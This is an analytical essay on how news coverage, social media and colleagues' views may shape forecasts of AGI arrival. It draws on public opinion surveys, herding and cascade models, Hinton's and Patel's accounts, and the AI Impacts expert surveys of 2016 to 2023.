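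Hoes and Gilardi recruited all their participants from Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users' answers differed significantly from those of their national sample on 82% of the AIMS questions, even though they had used Prolific's representative-sample option. Their comparison does not show whether headlines would influence the wider public more or less than Prolific users. People who know less about AI may be easier to persuade, but they may also be less attentive.

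*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI made readers more concerned, but stories about an identifiable victim had a larger effect than stories built on statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this accounted for the difference. This puts warnings about extinction at a disadvantage, because they concern billions of people and a harm that has not happened yet.

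There are some signs that the warnings of spring 2023 affected public opinion. On April 3, YouGov asked Americans whether they were worried that AI would cause human extinction and whether they supported a six-month pause in development. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis repeated the questions between May and July and got slightly higher figures for both (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). In the meantime, Hinton had left Google and leading researchers had signed the statement on extinction. But the two surveys drew on different panels, which could easily produce a small difference.

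*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) applies a similar design to AI experts. Each expert read one passage, chosen at random from four. Three were warnings about the future by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Because every expert read something, the study can compare the effects of arguments about AI risk with those of ordinary news, but it can't measure the effect of ordinary news itself.

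### When the public expects AGI

None of the headline experiments with the public measured when people expect AGI. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various harms and benefits of AI were within ten years, but did not ask about the arrival of AGI. The best evidence on dates is again the AIMS survey, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Respondents guess how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient, which is a different milestone from AGI.

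The median guess fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 years in April and May 2023, when 1,169 US adults took part. In Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, the change is not statistically significant. (The same report also puts the reduction at three years, which does not match the two medians.)

One possible reason expectations could halve without the change being significant is that people tend to guess in round numbers. If 49% of a sample answers five years or less and everyone else answers ten or more, the median is ten. If 2% then switch from ten to five, the median drops to five, although almost nobody has changed their mind.

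The median also leaves out people who think AI will never be sentient. If the news persuaded some of them that it might happen one day, their forecasts would be counted for the first time, and these would probably be distant dates that pushed the median later. This composition effect could have hidden a real shortening of other respondents' timelines. Respondents in 2023 thought it significantly more likely that AI would become sentient within 100 years, so something like this may have happened.

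Respondents also felt more threatened by AI and reported seeing more stories about it. But only nine of the 93 comparisons between the two waves showed a significant change, so most of the attitudes in the survey stayed roughly the same after the surge.

In the summer of 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked a separate sample of 1,099 US adults directly about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. They left all three terms undefined to see how people would respond to the words themselves. The median guesses for when each would arrive were between two and five years. Nobody had asked the same questions before ChatGPT, so these answers can't show whether the public's AGI timeline had moved. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the Sentience Institute ran another supplement in 2025, which would allow a comparison with the 2023 answers if it repeated the questions.

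Taken literally, the guesses imply that the public expects much faster progress than machine-learning researchers do, whose combined 2023 forecast for HLMI was 2047. Yet when Todd compared forecasts with later events, the public was among the groups that had underestimated AI progress the most. These findings are compatible if many people have no clear idea what AGI would be. In late 2024, 17% of the national AIMS sample thought that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% were not sure.

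What people picture when they hear "AI" probably matters too. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who takes "AGI" to mean a better chatbot could reasonably expect it within a few years. The answers also suggest that Kaiser's worry about readers getting their idea of "AI" from films has become less relevant since chatbots became common. However, the center had never asked the question before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

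### Optimism is not a forecast

In a 2025 Pew comparison reported by The Next Web, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This difference in optimism doesn't show which group expects AI to become more capable. An expert might be optimistic because they think AI will cure diseases, or because they think it will remain a modest and useful tool. A member of the public might expect harm because they think AI will be extremely powerful, or because they think it will be unreliable and companies will use it anyway.

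Survey questions about jobs come closer to measuring how capable people expect AI to become. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while overall concern hardly changed. But answers about jobs also depend partly on what people think employers will do, and a person could expect large job losses even from today's AI.

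In 2023, many people became worried about AI without expecting it to be able to do their work. In the month that Pew reported the 14-point rise in concern, it also published a survey of 5,057 adults. TechNewsWorld, summarizing both findings, noted that few Americans thought the technology would significantly affect their own jobs.

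## How coverage could reach an expert's forecast

Machine-learning researchers see many of the same headlines as everyone else, but they also read papers, try out models and talk to colleagues, so they already know much of what is in the news about AI. Coverage could still change their AGI forecasts by bringing them a result sooner, showing them a model's successes but few of its failures, letting them know what their colleagues expect, or prompting them to think about AGI at all.

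### Hearing about a result sooner

Suppose a researcher would ordinarily learn about a new result in August and then move their AGI estimate from 2050 to 2045. If the result goes viral in May, they make the same change three months early. A forecasting platform would record a jump when coverage peaked, but by September the forecast would be the same as it would have been without the coverage. Surveys held years apart would almost always miss the effect.

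The change in a researcher's forecast is permanent if they would otherwise never have heard of the result. That can easily happen, since the main AI conferences now accept thousands of papers and nobody reads them all. Coverage makes no difference to someone who already knew about the result, such as an employee of the company or a specialist who read the paper on the day it appeared.

Social media seems to affect which papers AI researchers notice. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share other people's new papers with a large audience. Half of the papers they shared had appeared online within the previous 24 hours, and 95% within the previous week.

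Weissburg and colleagues matched each shared paper with one from the same year and the same conference or journal. Matched papers also had to have titles and abstracts on a similar subject, and a similar number of authors with similar citation records. The researchers found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

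To check whether the two accounts pick better papers, Weissburg and colleagues looked up conference reviewers' scores. Both papers had scores in only 939 of the 7,222 distinct pairs, and in those pairs the shared papers had not scored significantly higher.

They then used the scores to adjust for hidden differences in quality. Suppose 60% of shared papers are highly cited, compared with 40% of their matches, and 52% have high review scores, compared with 48%. A tweet shouldn't affect what reviewers think, so the 4-point gap in review scores presumably reflects quality. Subtracting it from the 20-point gap in citations leaves an estimated sharing effect of 16 points. In the real data, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to have above-median citations before this adjustment. Afterwards the effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

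The adjustment works only if review scores capture whatever attracts both influencers and citations. A paper from a famous lab on a fashionable subject might attract both without impressing reviewers, and Weissburg and colleagues list hype among the things they could not measure. They also acknowledge randomized trials in which tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations. Randomization avoids this problem, but the trials were in other fields, where researchers use X less than they do in AI, so the result may not hold for machine learning.

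Tweets could cause citations without changing researchers' timelines. A citation shows that a researcher knew about a paper and had some use for it, possibly to criticize it. Most of the shared papers, such as those on document processing and on language models that invent references, have little bearing on when AGI will arrive. A researcher may cite a shared paper in place of a similar one, and so have much the same picture of progress as before. A link to a paper is also very different from a news story claiming that AGI is close. The study is good evidence that social media reaches researchers, since they write the citations, but it includes no forecasts from them.

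### Seeing the successes and few of the failures

Coverage can also mislead experts about how well a system works. Suppose 100 people try a new model on a hard kind of problem, it succeeds for 20 of them, and only those 20 post their results. A researcher who sees 20 successes and no failures might think the model is reliable. But the posts would look the same if 1,000 people had tried it and 980 had failed. Without knowing the number of attempts, the researcher can safely conclude only that the model sometimes succeeds.

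A researcher who forgets about the unreported failures will shorten their timeline too much, and it will stay too short until they learn about them. Researchers can guard against this by trying the model themselves, if the company gives them access, or by waiting for a test with a fixed set of tasks, which records failures as well as successes. Many experts know about the problem. *Terence Tao*, Patel's interview with the mathematician, includes a discussion of selection bias in reported AI discoveries. But knowing about this bias can also lead a researcher who has seen many misleading demonstrations to dismiss a real advance.

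A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives some idea of how skeptical experts are. The AAAI convened 24 experienced researchers, who worked on a report about the future of the field from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). They also surveyed 475 AI researchers, of whom 67% were from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

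The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes survey answers about hype. Of those who answered, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development". When asked how the mismatch was hindering AI research, 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% said that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

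These percentages describe only the 36% of respondents (about 170 people) who chose to answer questions on this theme, as the chapter warns. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose it, so the share of all AI researchers who hold these views could be much lower.

That 79% of respondents saw a mismatch is some evidence that experts resist hype, since people who think a claim is exaggerated will usually discount it. However, respondents were not asked whether the public overestimated or underestimated AI. The chapter takes the answers to mean that perception is overblown, but someone who thought the public underestimated AI would also have disagreed with the statement. Even experts who notice hype may not discount it enough.

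The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were asked how the mismatch was hindering research, not whether it was. If they are right, though, hype could affect forecasts even if no one believed it. Suppose publicity about language models attracts funding, and a researcher moves into the area for the jobs. They then see rapid progress every day and shorten their timeline as a result. If a survey asked what had changed their mind, they would cite their own work, not the publicity that led them to it.

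Investment can also speed up AI development. A forecaster who thinks that progress depends on investment has a good reason to expect AGI sooner when hype attracts investors, even if the coverage that attracted them was wrong. Hype might instead lead an expert to expect AGI later. *AI Perception vs. Reality* describes the "AI winters", periods when funding fell sharply after earlier bubbles burst. A researcher who expects another winter might lengthen their timeline as the hype grows.

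### Learning what colleagues expect

A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 may read an article reporting that several respected colleagues expect it in 2040. Even if the article gives no new facts about AI, the researcher may reasonably suspect that the colleagues know something he or she doesn't.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, propose a simple formula for how far people move toward a group's median estimate. People average their original estimate with the median, weighting their own by the share of the group they expect to outperform. If the median is 2040, a researcher in a group of ten who forecast 2060 and expects to do better than seven of the others would move only to 2054, while one who expects to do better than two would move to 2044. Confidence can therefore reduce this kind of influence. So can knowing that the colleagues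 all drew their conclusions from the same demonstration, because ten such opinions are worth little more than one.

When people base their opinions on each other's, a whole group can follow the few who happened to speak first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when each person is perfectly rational. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy the people before them, regardless of their own evidence.

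The model applies to any choice between two options, so it can describe researchers announcing, one at a time, whether AGI will arrive within ten years. They all start by thinking the chances are even. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. A researcher who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

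- Dana's evidence points to yes, so Dana says yes.
- Eli's evidence also points to yes, so Eli says yes. If it had pointed to no, it would have canceled out Dana's, and Eli would have tossed a coin.
- Farah's evidence points to no. But Farah knows that Dana's pointed to yes and that Eli's probably did too. Taking all three into account, Farah puts the chance of yes at 57% and says yes.
- Gus realizes that Farah would have said yes with either kind of evidence, and so learns nothing from Farah's answer. That leaves Gus in the same position Farah was in, and Gus says yes too.

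Everyone after Gus also says yes. An outside observer would see many experts agreeing, although only Dana's and Eli's evidence influenced their answers.

If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the chance that a long line of people ends up in the wrong cascade is (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. That chance is about 25% when the evidence is right 70% of the time. If nine of these people instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 10% of the time. When the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 37%. This is a concern for AGI forecasts because nobody has strong evidence about the date.

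Real forecasters differ from Dana and Eli in ways that make a cascade less likely. They usually give a date or a probability, which reveals more than a yes or no, and many publish their reasons. In the model, if everyone could see the evidence as well as the announcements, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's mind. News stories can undo some of this protection when a headline gives an expert's conclusion without the reasons, which puts readers in much the same position as Farah.

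Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it may be based on very little information, so a little new public information can reverse it. If cascades explained much of the movement in AGI timelines, we would expect sudden reversals after fairly minor news. The move toward longer timelines in late 2025 might be an example, but experts also had technical reasons for that change.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast their explanation with models in which people copy others to protect their reputations. For example, a researcher might give a journalist an earlier date for AGI to avoid seeming out of touch, without changing their private forecast. That would change the forecasts in the news, but it should have less effect on answers to a confidential survey.

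### Whether influence makes a group less accurate

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. In groups of twelve, 144 students at ETH Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. The students earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

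When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the group's range or outside it, yet the students became more confident.

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2045, and three forecasters expect it in 2030, 2040 and 2050. After they talk to each other, their forecasts are 2038, 2040 and 2042. Their average is still 2040, five years too early, but their range no longer includes 2045. A reader who took their agreement as a sign of certainty would be misled.

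Lorenz and colleagues use a formula in which the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. That is about 92 − 67 = 25 before the conversation and about 28 − 3 = 25 afterwards. The individual forecasters have become much more accurate on average, but the group's average is no more accurate than before. An expert who listens to colleagues may well improve their own forecast even as the panel's agreement becomes less informative.

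Later experiments found more benefit from social influence. Gürçay and colleagues asked undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to answer 16 factual questions individually, twice each. Between answers, some students discussed the question for 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, while others worked alone. Students who had talked gave significantly more accurate second answers on 75% of the questions, compared with none for those who had worked alone. Discussion also brought the estimates closer together on more than 80% of the questions.

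One difference is that these students could give reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers. If reasons are what help, an article that explains why an expert changed their forecast should do less harm than one that just reports the new date. But reasons can't be the whole explanation, because Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that seeing other people's estimates improved people's own, by a similar amount whether they saw all the estimates or an average.

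The effect of social influence also depends on the group's structure. Becker and Brackbill found that it reliably improves group estimates in decentralized networks, where no one person has much more influence than the rest. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that it made estimates worse in centralized networks, where a few people have much more influence than the others. Press coverage probably makes a network of experts more centralized, since it gives a few famous people a far larger audience than their colleagues have.

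But centralization isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralization depended on people's first estimates. Decentralized groups did better when these were spread evenly around a central value, but centralized groups did better when most were low and a few were extremely high, because a simple average gives the extreme guesses too much weight.

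AGI timelines probably look more like the second pattern, with many estimates within a few decades and some of a century or more. That doesn't mean experts should pay more attention to a few prominent colleagues. The advantage of giving a few people more influence is over a simple average, and Metaculus uses a median, which already limits the effect of extreme answers. Almaatouq and colleagues also assume that anyone in the group is equally likely to be the influential person, but journalists quote chief executives a great deal, and a researcher with a startling forecast is more newsworthy than one who expects nothing dramatic.

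All these experiments used questions whose answers the organizers could check. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that herding is even stronger where no correct answer exists yet, as with the date of AGI.

### Thinking about AGI because everyone asks

A computer scientist who works on database search might never have worked out a forecast for when AGI will arrive. After ChatGPT, relatives, students and reporters all ask for one. Their questions prompt the computer scientist to spend a few hours thinking about what was previously a guess, without providing any new information about AI.

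An expert who reconsiders a forecast could move it earlier or later. Someone who had assumed AGI was science fiction might look at the trend in capabilities and bring the date forward. Someone impressed by a chatbot might think through everything a surgeon does and push the date back, as Grace and colleagues suggest some respondents to the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) may have done.

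If coverage were prompting many researchers to think the question through, their answers should have become more consistent. People with a considered view should give much the same forecast whether a survey asks them for a year or for a probability, so the large gap between answers to those two versions of the HLMI question should shrink as AGI becomes a more common topic. Extra attention should make little difference to forecasters who had already spent years on the question.

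### Experts who have explained their change of mind

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. In the interviews that followed he gave several reasons:

- The latest language models, especially GPT-4, had made him realize how capable machines could become, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.
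- Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which "shocked me", he told Lazarus in The Spectator.
- Digital neural networks can share what they learn with one another far more efficiently than people can, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

None of these is a news story. Hinton had been a vice president at Google, so he was unlikely to need press coverage to learn about PaLM. His case fits the view that new capabilities changed forecasts directly. But his point about sharing concerns how neural networks differ from brains, and he could have made it before any of these models came out. Part of the change may therefore have come from thinking harder about what he already knew. He also told Lazarus that he had previously "kind of ignored" the danger that AI might wipe out humanity.

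It is harder to say how much each reason mattered, because Hinton emphasized different ones in different interviews and journalists chose which to print. His forecast has since shortened further. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that in April 2025 he thought there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years, and said that AI had developed faster than he had expected.

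The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not a machine-learning researcher but interviews many of them, gives a more detailed account in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026. Patel recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The essay places this change within the previous three months.

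Patel called the speed of AI's progress in mathematics a "really important update". Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where problems are well defined and results are easy to check. Patel also cites signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

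AI companies published much of this evidence themselves, and Patel remarks that they were solving famous mathematical problems partly to hype their next models. Company publicity therefore reached Patel, who recognized it as such and still treated the results as evidence. That is reasonable if the proofs are correct, because a company's motive for announcing a correct proof doesn't change its value as evidence. Companies' figures on their own research are harder for outsiders to check.

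Patel also mentions debating the question with people on and off the podcast. In a September episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) spoke to three researchers about developments at the leading edge of the field. Six days later, still in September, Patel (2026) discussed with an OpenAI researcher, in *Noam Brown*, what the progress in mathematics implied about automating AI research. Patel was therefore getting new results, arguments from colleagues and a reason to think about AGI all at once, and may not know how much each affected the forecast.

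Some evidence suggests that Patel was not simply swayed by excitement. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats an older objection that current models lack basic human learning abilities and are still worse than people at almost everything. Patel's new view is that AI could nonetheless automate AI research, and that this would soon remove the other limitations. Someone carried along by excitement would more likely have dropped the objection.

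People who followed the same news made different forecasts. Two weeks after the essay, the researcher Ege Erdil told Patel that his median for full automation was 2040 and that he saw about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side in the debate, put that chance above 50%. Both had followed the events that persuaded Patel. Those events may still have shortened Erdil's timeline, since his previous forecast could have been even later.

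First-person accounts have weaknesses as evidence. People often don't know what changed their minds, and they may settle on the reason that sounds best. A scientist, for example, will more readily credit a surprising result than a month of reading excited posts on X. People may also misremember what they used to think, which an older forecast can help check. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. This supports Patel's recollection of having been more cautious, although AGI and superintelligence are different milestones.

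Journalists are more likely to report on an eminent scientist who suddenly expects AGI decades sooner than on a researcher who said 2060 before ChatGPT and still said 2060 a year later. A collection of published accounts would therefore overstate how much experts as a group changed their forecasts.

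## Surveys of machine-learning researchers before and after ChatGPT

A survey, unlike a collection of published accounts, also counts researchers whose forecasts stayed the same after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues published results from three AI Impacts surveys of people who write machine-learning papers. The first took place in 2016, the second closed about four months before ChatGPT's release, and the third opened about ten months after it. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year.

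### Three published surveys and a fourth

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022, Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the people who had published there in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. The 2022 survey ran from June 12 to August 3. For the 2023 survey, they added three more conferences and a journal, found 20,066 addresses, and offered each person $50 to take part. It ran from October 5 to 24.

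| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| People answering on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People answering on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

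Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the milestone defined in terms of occupations instead of tasks. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's forecast for FAOL as 2138 in one place and 2136 in another. They first reported the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, before making small changes to their code and data cleaning.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon". The latest published survey was therefore run less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the series can't show whether the 2023 shift lasted.

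### From thousands of answers to one year

A respondent might give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these three points to estimate the respondent's probability for every other year. They then average all respondents' probabilities year by year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

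The date when the group's average forecast reaches 50% can move when only a few people change their minds. Suppose two researchers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 90% chance by 2050 and three give it 20%. The average is 48%, so the group's date falls after 2050. If one of the three goes up to 40%, the average becomes 52% and the date falls before 2050, although the other four have not changed their forecasts.

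*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers. With the published method, the average probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 but doesn't reach 80% until 2110. A straight line between those two points would put it at 56% in 2060, and the real figure is probably somewhat higher because the curve rises faster near 2047. The 2022 respondents gave 50% for 2060. The thirteen-year shift may therefore correspond to a rise of roughly ten percentage points in how likely researchers thought HLMI was by 2060, which is a real change of opinion but sounds less dramatic.

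The FAOL curve is even flatter and does not reach 80% until 2843. Opinion was also very polarized. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents who thought full automation nearly impossible by then and another who thought it nearly certain. A few people moving from one cluster to the other could shift the 50% date by decades, so the 48-year change between 2022 and 2023 deserves less weight than its size suggests.

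Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, using medians instead of averages, and got 2073 as the 50% date. He also found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than the FAOL results, which Grace had warned about when announcing the 2022 survey. The summary reposted in *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) describes the HLMI date as biased because it leaves out the FAOL answers. A reader who knew the surveys only from the news would probably have thought researchers expected full automation much sooner than many of them did.

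### What happened before each survey

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match that made news around the world. The survey followed later that year, and one of its questions compared the hundred million or so games AlphaGo had played against itself with the 50,000 Lee had probably played in his life. If excitement about the match had temporarily shortened researchers' timelines, those timelines should have lengthened again by 2022.

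Some forecasts moved later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 10% date for high-level machine intelligence moved four years later, and the 50% date for full automation of labor moved about 26 years later. When Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 concrete tasks with the 2016 results, 15 had later dates and 3 had earlier ones. The later task dates have a simpler explanation than fading excitement about AlphaGo. A researcher who said in 2016 that robots would fold laundry by 2021 had to name a later year in 2022, whatever they had felt about AlphaGo. The comparison for full automation of labor rests on only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

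The 50% date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 38, which is reasonable if AI had progressed about as fast as researchers had expected, so the stable date does not show that they learned nothing. The date could also have moved a long way after GPT-3 and then moved back, which two surveys six years apart would not show.

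The survey's own publicity may have added to this stability. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 invitation linked to a page about the 2016 survey, which had been the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017. Respondents who already knew the earlier result, or followed the link, may have given forecasts close to it. This would make the results of successive surveys more alike, so it can't explain the large change in 2023.

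The 2022 survey opened in the month of the LaMDA story and a month after DeepMind presented Gato. It was close to a test of the effect of publicity alone, because the claim that a chatbot was sentient gave researchers very little information about what the chatbot could do. The HLMI date of 2060 gives no sign that the publicity changed their forecasts. However, nobody had asked the same question that spring, so the survey could have missed a large effect. For example, researchers might have given a date of 2070 in April. Researchers may also find it easier to dismiss a claim about sentience than a chatbot they can try for themselves.

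The 2023 survey took place in October, about five months after coverage peaked. Excitement that fades within weeks should have mostly gone by then, so the shift in forecasts was probably more durable. It could still have depended on the news, since AI was still getting much more coverage than in 2022.

The change is too large to be explained by which researchers happened to answer. Grace and colleagues tested it on the half of respondents who named a year for each probability. They compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers, and found that the expected wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. About one year of that drop was time that passed between the surveys. The expected wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, but with a wider interval, from 13 to 62.

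Capabilities and publicity both grew between the two surveys, so a statistically significant difference in their results does not show what caused it. Another survey in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release but before most of the coverage, would have helped to separate the effects of capabilities and publicity.

### Who answered, and how the question was put

The 2023 survey included people from four new venues, and venue can affect forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that all the forecasts differed significantly by conference. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected it soonest.

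None of the venues added in 2023 specializes in human-level AI. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not, and the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by only about three months. For FAOL they differed by 6.3 years, while the overall forecast shifted by 48 years. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the change in HLMI and at most a small part of the change in FAOL.

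Non-response is harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to take part. But if optimists always answer more often, every survey will be too optimistic by a similar amount, and the difference between two surveys will still be about right. Non-response could have produced the shift only if the mix of people who answered changed between 2022 and 2023.

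ChatGPT may have made people who were already excited about AGI keener to respond to the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but this may have been enough to attract them. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Even if none of these people would have answered in 2022 and all of them were certain HLMI would arrive by 2060, removing them from the 2023 sample would lower the average probability for 2060 from at least 56% to about 53%, still above the 50% from 2022. An influx of enthusiasts could therefore explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it unless the influx extended well beyond this group.

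Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Respondents were less likely to work in industry. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations took part at only 69% of the average rate, but citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the others. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the 2023 forecast slightly earlier.

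In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. This difference doesn't seem to have affected the HLMI question much, since about 62% of respondents gave usable answers to it in both years.

Question wording can't explain the change either, because Grace and colleagues used the same two formats in both years and combined the answers in the same way. The people who gave probabilities always expect HLMI later than the other group, but even they put it 34 years away in 2023, less than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022.

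Respondents who named years in 2023 put HLMI half as far away. A gap that large suggests that many researchers were still making rough guesses after a year of constant discussion, and a change of mood probably shifts rough guesses more easily than careful estimates.

### Which forecasts moved most

In 2022 and 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the same 32 concrete tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. The 50% dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. This is much smaller than the thirteen-year shift for HLMI, which might suggest that researchers had become excited about AGI in general without seeing much change in what AI could do.

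Shifts in the forecast dates are hard to compare directly because the initial waits were so different. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 (37%) for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 142 years to 93 (35%) for full automation of labor (FAOL). Researchers expected most of the individual tasks within ten years, so moving a task's date by even one year could shorten the wait by a similar proportion. For example, if a task was six years away in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was four years away in 2023, a reduction of one third.

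Someone who decides that AI is progressing one and a half times as fast as they had thought should cut their forecast of the time to each milestone by a third. This brings nearby milestones forward by a year or two and distant ones by decades. The small average shift for tasks is therefore compatible with the large one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the difference isn't a sign of hype. But a general speed-up wouldn't explain why the dates for a third of the tasks moved later.

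The individual tasks suggest something more specific. Grace and colleagues tested each one separately on the respondents who named years, and the expected wait fell significantly for seven:

- writing a bestselling novel or story (6.1 years)
- answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5.0 years)
- beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers with a two-legged robot (3.5 years)
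- transcribing speech in noisy conditions (2.7 years)
- translating speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films (2.7 years)
- answering open-ended factual questions with the help of the web (2.3 years)
- constructing a video of a scene from a new angle (1.9 years)

Five of the seven tasks with significant changes involve language. Testing 32 tasks should produce one or two significant results by chance, and the result for the running robot may be one of them. Forecasts for folding laundry, assembling LEGO, playing Atari games and driving a truck did not change significantly.

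We would expect roughly this pattern if researchers were responding to what the new language models could do, since general excitement about AI should have moved the forecast for the laundry robot earlier too. But the news was also about chatbots that write and answer questions, so a researcher who had only read about ChatGPT might have changed the same forecasts as one who had spent a month using it.

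Two other results are harder to interpret. The expected wait until machines could replace AI researchers fell by about 22 years, compared with 5.9 years for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople. Respondents may have had good reasons for this, since they know that job best and language models had begun to write code. Forecasts for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal did not change, although mathematics later became one of the areas where AI advanced most. Researchers seem to have moved up their forecasts for abilities that AI had just demonstrated, while missing at least one that was coming.

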